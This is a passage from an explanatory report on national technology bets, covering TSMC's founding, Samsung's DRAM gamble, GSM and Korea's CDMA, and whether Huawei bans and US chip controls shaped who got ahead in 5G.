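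If the government kept its share through all three rounds, it invested $110 million to $140 million, or up to $240 million including the factory. That is less than Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project.

Besides money, Philips gave TSMC a license to its manufacturing technology and bought chips from it, and its patent agreements with other firms protected TSMC from lawsuits. Large American companies noticed that Philips trusted the foundry, and later became customers themselves. Some customers taught TSMC techniques it needed to make their chips, and the constantly changing products gave its engineers unusually broad experience.

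TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its *Company Profile*. The OECD's *The chip landscape* estimates that in September 2025 Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month for advanced logic chips, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. These figures are in 200-millimetre equivalents.

Taiwan's other bets were less successful. The government made biotechnology a priority in 1982, with modest results thirty years later. ITRI launched Vanguard in 1994 to make memory chips, but by the early 2000s Vanguard had given them up and become a foundry. UMC, which also became a foundry, once competed with TSMC on the most advanced chips and now specialises in other kinds, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan’s First Semiconductor Company* (2025). Singapore founded a state-backed chipmaker, Chartered Semiconductor, in the year TSMC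 was founded. Chartered also became a foundry but never caught up with TSMC, and an Abu Dhabi state investor bought it in 2009.

### Samsung's five bad years in memory chips

In February 1983, Samsung's chairman, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. South Korea mostly assembled chips at the time, and wafer processing made up only 4.3 percent of its chip production. Kim (1997), in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics*, writes that Samsung chose DRAM, the cheap memory that computers use in bulk, because the market was large, Japanese firms had shown that latecomers could win in it, and the designs were simple enough that success depended mainly on good manufacturing.

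Samsung bought designs from Micron, an American firm, and other memory technology from Sharp in Japan. It also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it could hire engineers it couldn't find at home. By December 1983 it had a working 64-kilobit DRAM. Asia Business Daily's *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?* estimates that this cut the company's lag behind the United States and Japan from over ten years to about four. Samsung completed its first plant in May 1984.

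Then the price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to 30 cents a year later. Samsung's investment in chips over 1984 and 1985 was three times its chip sales, and by the end of 1986 it had lost about 200 billion won, or $250 million. It still kept developing new generations of chips and building plants, using money from its telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses. Samsung was a chaebol, one of South Korea's family-controlled groups of companies, and the head office could move cash and its best engineers from one member company to another.

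The 1986 chip agreement between the United States and Japan made the investment pay off. Japanese makers cut production just as American computer companies needed more memory, and the price of 256-kilobit chips rose steeply from late 1987. Samsung earned back five years of investment in about one year. Its share of the world memory market rose from almost zero in 1984 to 1.4 percent in 1986, 5.6 percent in 1988 and 10.2 percent in 1993, when it became the market leader. By 1996 Korean firms had around 40 percent of DRAM sales, about the same as Japanese firms.

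The other two large Korean groups, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG), had similar access to money and engineers. Both became significant producers, but neither caught up with Samsung in those years. Hyundai also entered the chip business in 1983, but it chose a kind of memory that was harder to make, to avoid Japanese competition, and lost about two years because too few of its chips worked. It sold its American laboratory to Siemens, learned mass production by making chips for Texas Instruments, and first made a profit in 1988. Goldstar spread its risk over many kinds of chip and switched to DRAM only in 1989, after seeing Samsung's profits.

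Samsung had to make the same kind of bet with every generation of chip. When it designed its 4-megabit chip, its engineers disagreed about whether to dig the storage cells into the silicon or stack them on top. Lee's son and successor chose stacking, which was new, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. According to the same article, Samsung developed the first 64-megabit DRAM in 1992 and led the DRAM market for twenty years.

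Hyundai took over LG's chip business after the Asian financial crisis and nearly went bankrupt in 2001. Creditors, some of them state-owned banks, rescued what became SK Hynix. In early 2025 SK Hynix passed Samsung in DRAM revenue, mainly because it led in the memory that AI chips use. South Korea was still the leading country in DRAM. The OECD puts the country's capacity for standard memory at 4.58 million wafers a month, nearly twice China's.

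### What the Korean state paid for

State credit helped South Korea's chip industry mostly before 1983. In the 1970s the government steered cheap bank loans to heavy industry, chemicals and electronics, and expected exports in return. This made the chaebol large enough to survive years of losses in a new business. The next government was fighting inflation and wary of American complaints about subsidies. Kim concludes that it gave the chip firms no meaningful direct help during the worst years, 1983 to 1986. The ministries became interested once Samsung had succeeded.

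In August 1986 the South Korean government started a joint project with Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar to develop the 4-megabit chip. Public bodies paid about $50 million and the three companies about $47 million. The project was modelled on Japan's VLSI consortium, but the companies didn't trust one another enough to share a laboratory. Each worked alone, and the government offered more subsidised credit to whoever did best. Samsung had already begun its own design, so the project probably only saved it some time. Hyundai and Goldstar gained more, because they learned about Samsung's work at the regular evaluation meetings.

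Korea's success was also narrow. Memory made up 84.7 percent of the country's chip production in 1993 but only 19.4 percent of the chips that Korean industry used, and the country imported most of the rest. Shin (2015) also cautions that leadership can be hard to measure, since Samsung clearly overtook Toshiba in flash memory market share, but it was hard to say that Samsung's technology was better.

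### What a phone standard fixes

A mobile phone standard is a set of rules that lets any phone that follows it work with any network that does too. The rules cover the radio frequencies, how callers share them, how speech is converted into bits, and how a moving caller is passed from one base station to the next. In GSM, for example, each channel is 200 kilohertz wide and eight callers take turns on it, each about 217 times a second, an arrangement called time-division multiple access (TDMA). Manufacturers decide the phone's design, chips and price.

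A large shared market makes equipment cheaper. If a company spends €50 million developing a phone, development costs €100 a phone when it sells 500,000 and €5 when it sells 10 million. Production costs also fall with experience. At the 20 percent learning rate that Wright found in aircraft, a company that has made twenty times as many phones as its rival would have a unit cost about 38 percent of the rival's. A bigger market also attracts more manufacturers, so operators can bargain for lower prices.

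### How Europe agreed on GSM

Europe had no such market in 1982. Dupuis (2007) recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* that most operators were state monopolies that protected their national equipment makers. A phone from one country was often useless in the next. That year the Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design a common digital system.

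The last dispute was over channel width. In early 1987 most countries accepted the narrow channels that the Nordic engineers preferred, but France held out, largely because its manufacturer Alcatel had backed a different design. According to Ericsson's *All agreed*, Alcatel gave in after a seminar that April, where its head of mobile technology realised the others would go ahead without it. The group accepted a couple of minor French proposals to save appearances, and ministers settled the matter in Bonn on 19 May 1987.

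The technical agreement didn't oblige anyone to buy anything, though. On 7 September 1987, fifteen operators from thirteen countries signed a memorandum in Copenhagen whose main promises were that their next networks would follow the common standard and would open in 1991. Stephen Temple, the British official who led the drafting, said the first promise created a market that manufacturers could plan for and the second gave it momentum. The European Community also reserved frequencies around 900 megahertz. Operators signed ten contracts for network equipment in autumn 1988, and the first commercial networks were in service by 1992 (Hillebrand, 2007, *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*).

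In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time and chance determines which technology gets ahead. The European operators avoided that contest by choosing GSM together. By 2003 GSM had 69 percent of the world's mobile subscribers.

### How far GSM helped Nokia and Ericsson

Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, argues that GSM made European manufacturers world leaders by giving them a market large enough for economies of scale. The market shares support a weaker version of this. Palmberg and Martikainen (2003), in *Overcoming a Technological Discontinuity*, compare shares of phones for NMT, the Nordic countries' earlier analogue standard, in 1985 with shares of GSM phones around 2000:

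| Company | NMT phones, 1985 (%) | GSM phones, about 2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 26 | 31 |
| Motorola (United States) | 6 | 14 |
| Ericsson | 15 | 10 |
| Siemens | 9 | 5 |
| Panasonic (Japan) | 9 | 5 |

Nokia was already the leader before GSM, and an American company gained the most. Siemens had the largest home market in Europe but lost almost half of its share. Nokia's market grew, and a third of a worldwide business was worth far more than a quarter of a Nordic one. Ericsson lost ground in phones and moved them into a joint venture with Sony in 2001, but became the largest maker of mobile network equipment. In a thesis on the two standards, Manninen attributes the Nordic lead to the way those countries had approached standards from the start.

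Nokia led the phone market for about fourteen years. It passed Motorola as the largest manufacturer in 1998 and had about 40 percent of the world market in 2003. After Apple's iPhone appeared in 2007, customers began to choose phones for their software and apps, and Nokia's software was older and clumsier. Samsung overtook Nokia in 2012, and in 2014 Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft. The GSM standard did not protect Nokia, because Apple and Samsung could also use it and its successors.

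The advantage in network equipment lasted longer. Nokia and Ericsson are still two of the few suppliers of complete mobile networks, while Motorola and the other large North American makers have left the business, merged or gone bankrupt.

### Japan's PDC and South Korea's CDMA

Japan's digital phone standard, PDC, was well engineered. It fitted three callers into a 25-kilohertz channel, or about 8 kilohertz each, while GSM used 25 kilohertz per caller. The real gain in capacity was smaller, because GSM could reuse the same frequencies in cells closer together, but PDC suited a crowded country. The operator NTT DoCoMo opened its PDC network in 1993, and tens of millions of people used it. In 1999 DoCoMo added i-mode, one of the first successful mobile internet services.

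Hardly any foreign operator adopted Japan's PDC standard, so Japanese manufacturers built phones to DoCoMo's specifications for a rich home market and had to develop separate GSM models to sell abroad. Japan changed course in 2001, when DoCoMo opened one of the first networks on an international third-generation standard, but Japanese phone makers never became major exporters, and most later left the business. China also developed its own standard, TD-SCDMA, for third-generation phones.

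South Korea chose code-division multiple access (CDMA), a foreign technology that nobody had used commercially. In CDMA, callers use the same frequencies at the same time, and each phone picks out its own call by a code. Korea's state telecoms institute, ETRI, signed a development agreement in 1991 with the American company Qualcomm, which held most of the patents. ETRI estimated that CDMA would carry ten times as many callers as analogue systems and three times as many as time-division multiple access (TDMA). It also feared that TDMA would leave the country dependent on European and American suppliers again, according to ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*.

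Korean manufacturers preferred GSM, and the ministry of commerce wanted a TDMA system. The communications ministry pushed CDMA through by bringing its deadline forward two years. Two operators opened CDMA services between January and April 1996, which ETRI describes as the first in the world. Koreans bought about a million phones that year, most of them from domestic makers. RCR Wireless reported that Samsung had a contract to supply the American operator Sprint with 300,000 phones in 1997 and a million in 1998.

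According to *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, Korean firms caught up in CDMA by creating a new technological path, whereas in DRAM they skipped stages of an existing one. The CDMA path was expensive, and Korean firms had paid Qualcomm about $450 million in royalties by 1999. In 2016 the Korea Fair Trade Commission announced a penalty of 1.03 trillion won against Qualcomm for abusing its position (*Strict Sanctions on Qualcomm's Abuse of Cellular SEPs*). Most of the world stayed with GSM and its successors, but Samsung made phones for both kinds of network, so the CDMA decision gave it an early start without confining it to the smaller market.

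### What else the successful bets had

| Bet | Customers abroad | Technology from abroad | Later investment | Weaker firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's foundry | American chip designers and manufacturers | RCA, then Philips | New capital within a year or so, then every generation | UMC left the leading edge |
| Korean memory | About 90% of chip output in 1994 | Micron, Sharp, Hitachi | Through the slump of 1985–86 and later ones | LG's chip business merged into Hyundai's |
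| GSM | Most of the world by 2003 | Some, including Motorola's patents | Regular upgrades for mobile data | Several Nordic phone makers disappeared |
| Japan's PDC | Almost none | Little | Steady, including i-mode | Most lived on orders from home operators |
| Korea's CDMA | The United States above all | Qualcomm | State research funds, then third-generation networks | LG stopped making phones in 2021 |

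Japan had capable engineers, patient investment and a large home market, so PDC differed from the other bets most clearly in its lack of export customers. Foreign buyers could go elsewhere, so Samsung and TSMC learned early when their products weren't good enough. Sales to those buyers also paid for the next factory. Five famous cases can't establish a rule, though, and Chartered struggled despite having foreign customers.

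Chipmakers faced a real threat of failure, but not equally. The Taiwanese government let UMC fall behind and Vanguard change its business. Korean creditors rescued Hynix from failure, which is part of the reason South Korea now has two leading memory makers.

### Which choice comes closest to decisive?

The founding of TSMC comes closest to passing all four checks cleanly. The government had real alternatives, because it could have left chips to private investors, who had shown little interest, or put its money into memory as the Koreans did. The trend also changed. Taiwan had been falling further behind after the RCA licence, but after 1987 it gained on the leaders for about three decades, until TSMC took the lead in manufacturing technology around 2018.

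Whether the choice caused the change is harder to judge. Chartered shows that state money and a factory without products of its own weren't enough. TSMC also had Chang, the staff ITRI had been training since 1976, and Philips's patents, and it opened just as American designers were starting companies without factories. Somebody would probably have built a large foundry for them, though not necessarily in Taiwan.

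Samsung's 1983 entry into memory chips passes the first two checks at least as well, and Goldstar's slower progress suggests that the early commitment mattered. But a company chairman made the decision, and the timing worked out because of a trade agreement nobody in Seoul could have foreseen. Memory is also an easier market for a determined rival to enter, and China already has the second-largest memory capacity.

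GSM is a weaker example of a national bet that paid off. Adopting it was a real choice, since the operators could have kept their national systems. But the Nordic firms were already ahead before 1987, and some of the gains went to Motorola, an American company. A new generation of phone standards also arrives about every ten years, which gives other countries another chance to choose.

The fourth check works differently for a bet that paid off. Taiwan has no reason to undo its choice, so the check is how much it would cost others to take its position away. Germany's subsidy for Intel at Magdeburg failed to do so. The United States has gone further. The OECD counts 0.62 million wafers a month of new advanced logic capacity planned or under construction there. If companies build all of it, the American total will be 1.46 million, slightly less than Taiwan had in September 2025, and some of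 those plants will belong to TSMC.

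## Did buying or refusing Huawei equipment decide who got ahead in 5G?

The European operators who agreed on GSM in 1987 were choosing a standard. By the time 5G arrived, companies from all over the world were writing one standard together through an international body called 3GPP. Each country still had to decide whose equipment to install, and after 2018 governments argued about whether to use Huawei's. The United States also decided to cut Huawei off from advanced chips. Talk of a "5G race" tends to treat the standard, the equipment decisions and the chip restrictions as one contest.

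### China's own standard and the shared one

China had tried a national standard for 3G. State-owned Datang developed TD-SCDMA with Siemens, and the International Telecommunication Union accepted it in 2000 as one of several 3G standards. The government then delayed issuing 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first network, largely to give TD-SCDMA time to mature. China Mobile, the biggest operator, had to use it, while its two rivals used foreign standards. Good phones were scarce, and hardly any operators abroad built networks with it. China Mobile still had close to 200 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, so a large home market kept the standard in use, much as Japan's had done for PDC.

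China changed course with 4G. TD-SCDMA sent and received on the same frequencies, alternating many times a second, while most foreign systems used a separate channel for each direction. Chinese companies got the alternating method into LTE, the worldwide 4G standard, as one of its two versions, and phone makers could support both with one chip. Most 5G networks now use that method in the mid-band, the frequencies around 3.5 gigahertz that combine good speed with reasonable range, so Chinese engineers had years of relevant practice. It's hard to tell how much of this experience came from TD-SCDMA, because Huawei had also learned a lot by selling GSM and other foreign-standard equipment abroad.

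By 2016 Huawei could win arguments inside 3GPP. The members had to choose error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that a phone can repair a damaged signal. They chose the polar codes that Huawei supported for the control channel, which carries a network's instructions to phones. For the much larger data channels, they chose a type that Qualcomm and others preferred.

Patents on a standard bring in royalties and bargaining power. Anyone who makes a 5G phone needs a licence for every patent essential to the standard. Huawei announced in 2021 that it would charge at most $2.50 a phone. If makers paid that on all the roughly 800 million 5G phones sold in a year, Huawei would earn $2 billion, less than 2 percent of its revenue. It reported about $630 million from licensing in 2024. Companies also swap licences, so Huawei's patents reduce what it pays to others, but they don't oblige any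 operator to buy its base stations.

ABI Research's *Geopolitics are Strangling the Global Telecoms Supply Chain* (2021) counts Huawei and other Chinese companies among the top sources of patents declared to 3GPP. Companies make these declarations themselves, and many of the patents turn out not to be essential to the standards. Pascal's *Market Landscape* (2025) explains that the research firm Omdia leaves patents out of its ranking of equipment makers because rival firms' claims contradict each other and Omdia thinks other things matter more.

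### Who refused Huawei, and when

Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. The company first sold telephone switches in small Chinese towns, then mobile equipment abroad. By the late 2010s it was the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment. Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE had about 40 percent of the European market in 2019, according to McCaskill's *European Huawei and ZTE 5G ban would cost operators €55bn*.

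| Date | Country | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Australia | Kept suppliers that might take orders from a foreign government out of 5G |
| November 2018 | New Zealand | Rejected the operator Spark's plan to use Huawei for 5G |
| December 2018 | Japan | Adopted government buying rules that in effect excluded Huawei, and operators followed |
| May 2019 | United States | Gave itself power to block purchases of foreign equipment, and restricted sales to Huawei |
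| January 2020 | United Kingdom | Capped Huawei at 35% of an operator's radio access network, with no role in the core |
| July 2020 | United Kingdom | Banned new purchases after December 2020 and ordered removal from 5G by the end of 2027 |
| July 2020 | France | Began giving operators permits for Huawei equipment that expire after three to eight years |
| October 2020 | Sweden | Barred Huawei and ZTE from new 5G networks |
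| May 2021 | India | Left Huawei out of its 5G trials, and operators later built without it |
| May 2022 | Canada | Announced a ban, with removal from 5G by mid-2024 |
| July 2024 | Germany | Agreed with operators to clear the core by the end of 2026 and Huawei's management software from other parts by 2029 |

Supporters of a ban argued that Beijing could make Huawei spy on or disrupt other countries' networks. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. A supplier also updates the software in base stations for years after selling them, so it could add a flaw after the equipment had passed testing, or stop maintaining the network during a crisis. Australian officials thought 5G would move sensitive functions out of the network's core and towards the antennas, so excluding Huawei only from the core wouldn't work. In March 2019, a British board that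 examined Huawei's products reported that the company had made no material progress on earlier problems, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei ban will cost UK plc £6.8bn, delay 5G*. British officials attributed those problems to poor engineering and didn't accuse the Chinese state of causing them.

Huawei denied that its products were a security risk, and McCaskill points out that the American government had produced no evidence of wrongdoing. A German investigation in 2018 also found no evidence of spying. Operators added that a country with two suppliers is more exposed to a fault or bankruptcy at one of them than a country with three. These are good replies to the claim that Huawei was already spying for Beijing, but they don't settle whether Beijing would use its leverage in a conflict, for example over Taiwan. A ban works more like insurance against that, and the 5G statistics can't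 show whether it was worthwhile.

Britain reversed its Huawei policy in 2020 more because of American chip controls than because of new evidence about the company. In January, British officials had decided they could manage the risk if Huawei stayed out of the core of the network. In May the United States tightened its chip controls, so Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around parts that British inspectors didn't know and couldn't vouch for. In July Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks.

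### What forecasters expected the bans to cost

Most of the forecasts came from organisations that opposed a ban. McCaskill describes a leaked 2019 report by the GSMA, an association of mobile operators whose members also include equipment makers such as Huawei. According to the report, a European ban on Huawei and ZTE would cost €55 billion and delay 5G by 18 months. Half the cost would come from higher prices once operators had fewer suppliers. Computer Weekly covers a study by Assembly Research for Mobile UK, the trade body of the four British network operators. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of Restricting Competition in 5G Network Equipment* (2019) covered eight countries, and Oxford Economics (2020) covered 31 European ones. Both studies were done for Huawei. The British government's own estimate appears in GSMA Intelligence's *Huawei’s ban in the UK* (2020).

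| Forecast | Who paid | Cost of a ban | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA, 2019 | Its members | €55 billion in Europe | 18 months |
| Assembly Research, 2019 | British operators | £4.5–6.8 billion in the UK | 18–24 months |
| Oxford Economics, 2019 | Huawei | 8–29% higher 5G investment costs in eight countries | Millions fewer people covered in 2023 |
| Oxford Economics, 2020 | Huawei | Almost €3 billion a year in 31 countries | 56 million fewer people covered in 2023 |
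| UK government, 2020 | Taxpayers | Up to £2 billion | Up to three years |

The cost estimates in the table measure different things. Assembly Research mainly counted economic benefits that Britain would get later or never, using the government's estimates of what 5G was worth. The government counted what operators would have to spend. It also expected the longest delay, even though it was announcing the ban and had reason to play down the damage.

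The forecasts for Europe assumed a general ban that never came. Huawei was still the third-largest supplier of radio access equipment in Europe in 2025, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*. The GSMA's €55 billion forecast therefore can't be tested, though it was nearly twice what Oxford Economics implied for a decade in a similar group of countries. The price forecasts are hard to check even where governments did ban Huawei, because, as Pascal writes, prices for this equipment are highly confidential and vary by client and project. Britain is the best test, because the ban happened there and two sets of forecasters had given figures in advance.

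### Britain after the ban

In 2019 Assembly Research thought Britain might be the first Western country to launch 5G at scale. By mid-2025 Britain was close to the EU average for 5G availability, roughly the share of time that users spend connected to 5G. Availability was 45.2 percent in Britain, according to figures from the network-testing company Ookla reported by RCR Wireless, and 44.5 percent in the EU, according to GSMA's *5G Coverage in Europe*. British operators had covered most of the population by about 2022, five years before the government's target date, though the target wasn't demanding.

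Britain's slow start on standalone 5G gives some support to the forecast of a delay. Early 5G networks attached new radios to the existing 4G core, which was quick and cheap. A standalone network has its own 5G core, which responds faster and lets an operator reserve part of the network for a particular customer. ISPreview's *Global Ookla Study Reveals UK Progress on 5G Standalone Mobile Broadband* (2026) reports that only 1.7 percent of British 5G speed tests ran on standalone networks at the end of 2024, but 7 percent did a year later. Britain may well have started late because its engineers were busy replacing Huawei equipment. But it's now ahead of Europe as a whole, where standalone networks carried 2.8 percent of tests, and well ahead of Germany, which left Huawei in place. If the ban delayed Britain by two or three years, its neighbours were delayed about as long without one.

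The government's £2 billion figure looks plausible. BT, one of the operators most dependent on Huawei, expected to spend about £500 million over five years. Vodafone and Three had Huawei equipment too, but there doesn't seem to be a published total for the industry.

### Countries that bought and countries that refused

*The State of 5G 2026* (Amaya and Bahia, 2026) scores 46 markets on their 5G infrastructure and services at the end of 2025. It was published by GSMA Intelligence, the association's research arm, and its scores cover factors from spectrum and base stations to the price of a phone. The table sets some of these scores beside Ookla's figures for the share of 5G speed tests on standalone networks. Ookla's figures are as reported by Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), iPhone in Canada's *Canada Ranks 2nd in G7 for 5G Standalone Share, Reveals Ookla Data* (2026), IEEE ComSoc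 Technology Blog's *5G in Europe* and, for India, Agence Europe.

| Country | Huawei in 5G radio networks | 5G index score | Standalone share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Main supplier | 70 | 81 |
| United States | Refused | 69 | 32 |
| Austria | Allowed | 63 | 9 |
| Germany | Allowed | 61 | 2.5 |
| Canada | Refused | 60 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | Refused | 59 | 7 |
| Spain | Allowed | 59 | 8 |
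| France | Limited permits | 58 | 6 |
| India | Refused | 41 | 52 |

The scores hardly depend on whether a country bought Huawei equipment. The seven rich countries in the index that refused it (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the United States) average about 62. The eight where operators built part of their 5G radio networks with it (Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and Switzerland) average about 61. Adding Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which also bought from Huawei and hold three of the top four places, would raise the second average to between 64 and 65. But these three countries are small, rich and mostly urban, which makes a good network relatively easy to build.

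The choice of supplier alone doesn't explain the extremes within Europe either. Ookla's availability figure was 83.9 percent for Denmark, whose largest operator replaced Huawei with Ericsson in 2019, and 77.8 percent for Sweden. It was 29.9 percent for Hungary, whose government is one of the friendliest to Huawei in the EU. But Belgium, where the two main operators switched from Huawei to Nokia in 2020, was last with 11.9 percent. Its 5G auction took place only in 2022, after politicians had argued for years over how to share the proceeds.

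Ookla found that 5G availability was more closely associated with the timing of spectrum awards, coverage obligations, subsidies and building rules than with population density, the number of operators or urbanisation. An EU report summarised by Agence Europe likewise cites late auctions, expensive spectrum and differing licence terms as problems. Spain got ahead in standalone 5G by subsidising it with EU recovery money. In the United States, T-Mobile gained a large block of mid-band spectrum by buying its rival Sprint in 2020, and used it to open a nationwide standalone network early. Median standalone speeds are about 404 megabits a second in the United States and 205 in Europe, according to Mashdigi's *Global Status of 5G Standalone Networks in 2026*.

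India is the clearest evidence that a country can build 5G quickly without Huawei. Its operators began selling 5G in October 2022 and built their networks mostly with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and local suppliers. *Digital Decade 2026* (European Commission, 2026) lists India, South Korea, Japan and China as countries that consistently had higher household coverage than the EU. India's low index score comes from other things, such as the cost of phones relative to income.

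Huawei equipment was available in most EU countries, but the EU still fell behind. 5G reaches 96.8 percent of EU households, but mid-band 5G reaches only 74.8 percent. About 21 percent of the EU's mobile base stations run standalone 5G, compared with 36 percent in the United States, 35 percent in China and 26 percent in Japan.

### Why the length of notice matters

Switching suppliers could be expensive because early 5G was added to existing 4G networks, and equipment from different makers worked together badly. An operator with Huawei's 4G radios that wanted Ericsson's 5G usually had to replace the 4G radios as well. Similar switching costs keep countries on old railway gauges, but telecoms equipment wears out much sooner than a railway.

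Suppose an operator has Huawei radios that cost €1 billion and last eight years, and their ages are evenly spread from new to eight years old. If the government orders their immediate removal, the operator loses on average half of their working life, worth €500 million. With three years' notice, many of the radios would have needed replacing anyway, and the loss falls to about €195 million. Britain gave its operators more than seven years, and with seven years' notice the loss is about €8 million. These figures exclude labour and the higher prices charged by the remaining suppliers, and they assume that the operator buys nothing more from Huawei in the meantime.

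The United States shows what a faster removal costs. Its large carriers had hardly used Huawei, but many rural ones had bought its cheap equipment. Congress ordered them to remove it and provided $1.9 billion in 2020. The eligible costs came to almost $5 billion, so some carriers stopped halfway, and Congress added the missing $3.08 billion only in December 2024. The cost was large for the roughly 120 mostly small companies involved, but very small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that US operators invest each year.

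A ban can also hurt a country's exporters. After Sweden excluded Huawei, Ericsson's share of a large joint contract for Chinese operators fell to about 2 percent in 2021, from about 11 percent in an earlier round. Ericsson had lobbied against the ban.

### Did 5G bring early adopters the promised gains?

The fear of falling behind rested on large promises. In 2017 the consultancy IHS Markit, in a study for Qualcomm, forecast that 5G would enable $12.3 trillion of sales in 2035. American officials also argued that the United States got Uber and the rest of the app economy by being early with 4G. That argument was doubtful, because the first commercial 4G networks opened in Sweden and Norway in 2009, and the iPhone was older than 4G.

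Even the forecasts that Huawei paid for implied small economic effects. Oxford Economics estimated that restricting a supplier would reduce American GDP in 2035 by $21.9 billion in its central case. That is less than 0.1% of American GDP in 2024, and far too small to show up in the national accounts.

Seven years after the first launches, operators have gained little from 5G. Amaya and Bahia, who work for the operators' association, find that recurring revenue has stayed almost flat in most markets and fallen slightly in parts of Europe, while the need for investment has grown. Exceptions include China, where operators' revenue has grown by about 8 percent a year since 5G launched, helped by sales to factories, ports and hospitals, and home broadband over 5G in the United States, which had more than 15 million customers at the end of 2025. Verizon earned $2.1 billion from that service in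 2024, or about 1.6 percent of its total revenue.

South Korea launched nationwide 5G in April 2019, hours ahead of an American rival. If launching early helped any country, it should have helped this one. South Korea has good coverage and a high index score. But its three operators built so little in the very high frequencies meant for the most futuristic services that the government cancelled those licences in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the country's competition authority also fined them 33.6 billion won for exaggerating 5G speeds.

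Operators' revenue leaves out some of the economic gain. Customers get faster data for about the same money, and some businesses may have become more productive in ways nobody has measured. Economists often find that new technologies take decades to change how firms work. Still, a country that built its network two years later than its neighbour seems to have lost little by waiting, and it could buy cheaper and better equipment.

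### How the United States cut off Huawei's chips

The American measures against Huawei had much larger effects than any refusal to buy from it. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to sell to it. New Huawei phones came without Google's apps, which made them hard to sell outside China. Huawei could still design its own processors and have TSMC make them.

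In May 2020 the department closed that route by requiring a licence for any chip made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software, wherever the factory was. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. An August 2020 rule extended the controls to chips designed by other firms, which stopped Huawei from buying standard parts from Taiwan or South Korea. CoCom's members had to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The United States could bind factories abroad without such agreement because they depended on a few American suppliers.

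Huawei sold about 240 million phones in 2019 and was briefly the world's largest phone maker in mid-2020. It sold about 35 million in 2021. Part of the fall came from selling its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get chips for its phones. The company's total revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021.

Huawei took about three years to recover. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC made without EUV machines. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. By 2025 Huawei was again among the largest phone sellers in China, though it sold few phones in Europe. Its revenue rose 22 percent in 2024 to 860 billion yuan, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei maintains top spot in RAN market amid stabilization*. That was about 3 percent below its 2020 peak. Huawei also makes AI chips called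 Ascend.

Huawei's network business never collapsed. Base stations can run on older chips, and a company needs far fewer chips for them than for phones, so the stocks Huawei had built up before September 2020 lasted a long time. Pascal ranks Huawei first in world revenue from radio access equipment in 2024, with 34.2 percent, and third outside China, with 20.9 percent. It gained share again in 2025 and moved up to second place outside China. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports that it was still first worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 Huawei had a record 41 percent of all telecoms equipment revenue outside North America, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei Achieves 41% Global Telecom Equipment Market Share*.

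Much of this strength comes from Huawei's home market. In 2024 Ericsson had 25.7 percent of the world market and 36 percent of the market outside China. If Ericsson sells very little in China, these shares imply that China makes up about 30 percent of the world market. On that assumption, Huawei had roughly two-thirds of the Chinese market and earned somewhat more than half of its radio revenue there.

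In January 2021, ABI Research predicted that the restrictions would make Huawei cut back its research and delay 5G worldwide by several years. Instead, Huawei's research spending rose from 142 billion yuan in 2020 to 180 billion in 2024, and by the end of 2025 5G networks covered more than half of the world's population. ABI was more accurate when it warned that Huawei would turn to chips made in China.

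Refusing Huawei didn't give the United States a major equipment maker either. The five largest suppliers, Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung, had 97 percent of the radio access market in the third quarter of 2026, and none of them is American. Congress set aside $1.5 billion in 2022 to help new suppliers whose parts would work with each other's, but the largest American one, Mavenir, remains small. The bans have mainly helped Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea.

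### Europe's unfinished rules

EU governments agreed on a "toolbox" of 5G security measures in January 2020. BISI's *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* stresses that the toolbox wasn't legally binding. Several countries were slow to remove Huawei equipment because of the cost, according to TelecomLead's *EU Plans Phase-Out of High-Risk Tech Suppliers in Critical Sectors*.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to make the toolbox's approach compulsory. The Commission or any three member states could ask for an EU-wide risk assessment, and the EU could then publish a list of high-risk suppliers. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from publication to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). Fixed and satellite networks would get separate deadlines.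 In other sectors the Commission could ban risky components case by case.

The heads of 17 European operators warned that compulsory removal under the proposal could drain the money for 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reports that China's trade promotion council argues the draft breaks World Trade Organization rules. EU governments have also asked for a more flexible deadline that reflects the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

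In late November 2026, EU governments reportedly dropped the proposed power to name whole countries as cyber risks because they feared Chinese retaliation. They want to keep the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies, according to Kitson (2026), *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. The governments and the European Parliament must still agree on the law.

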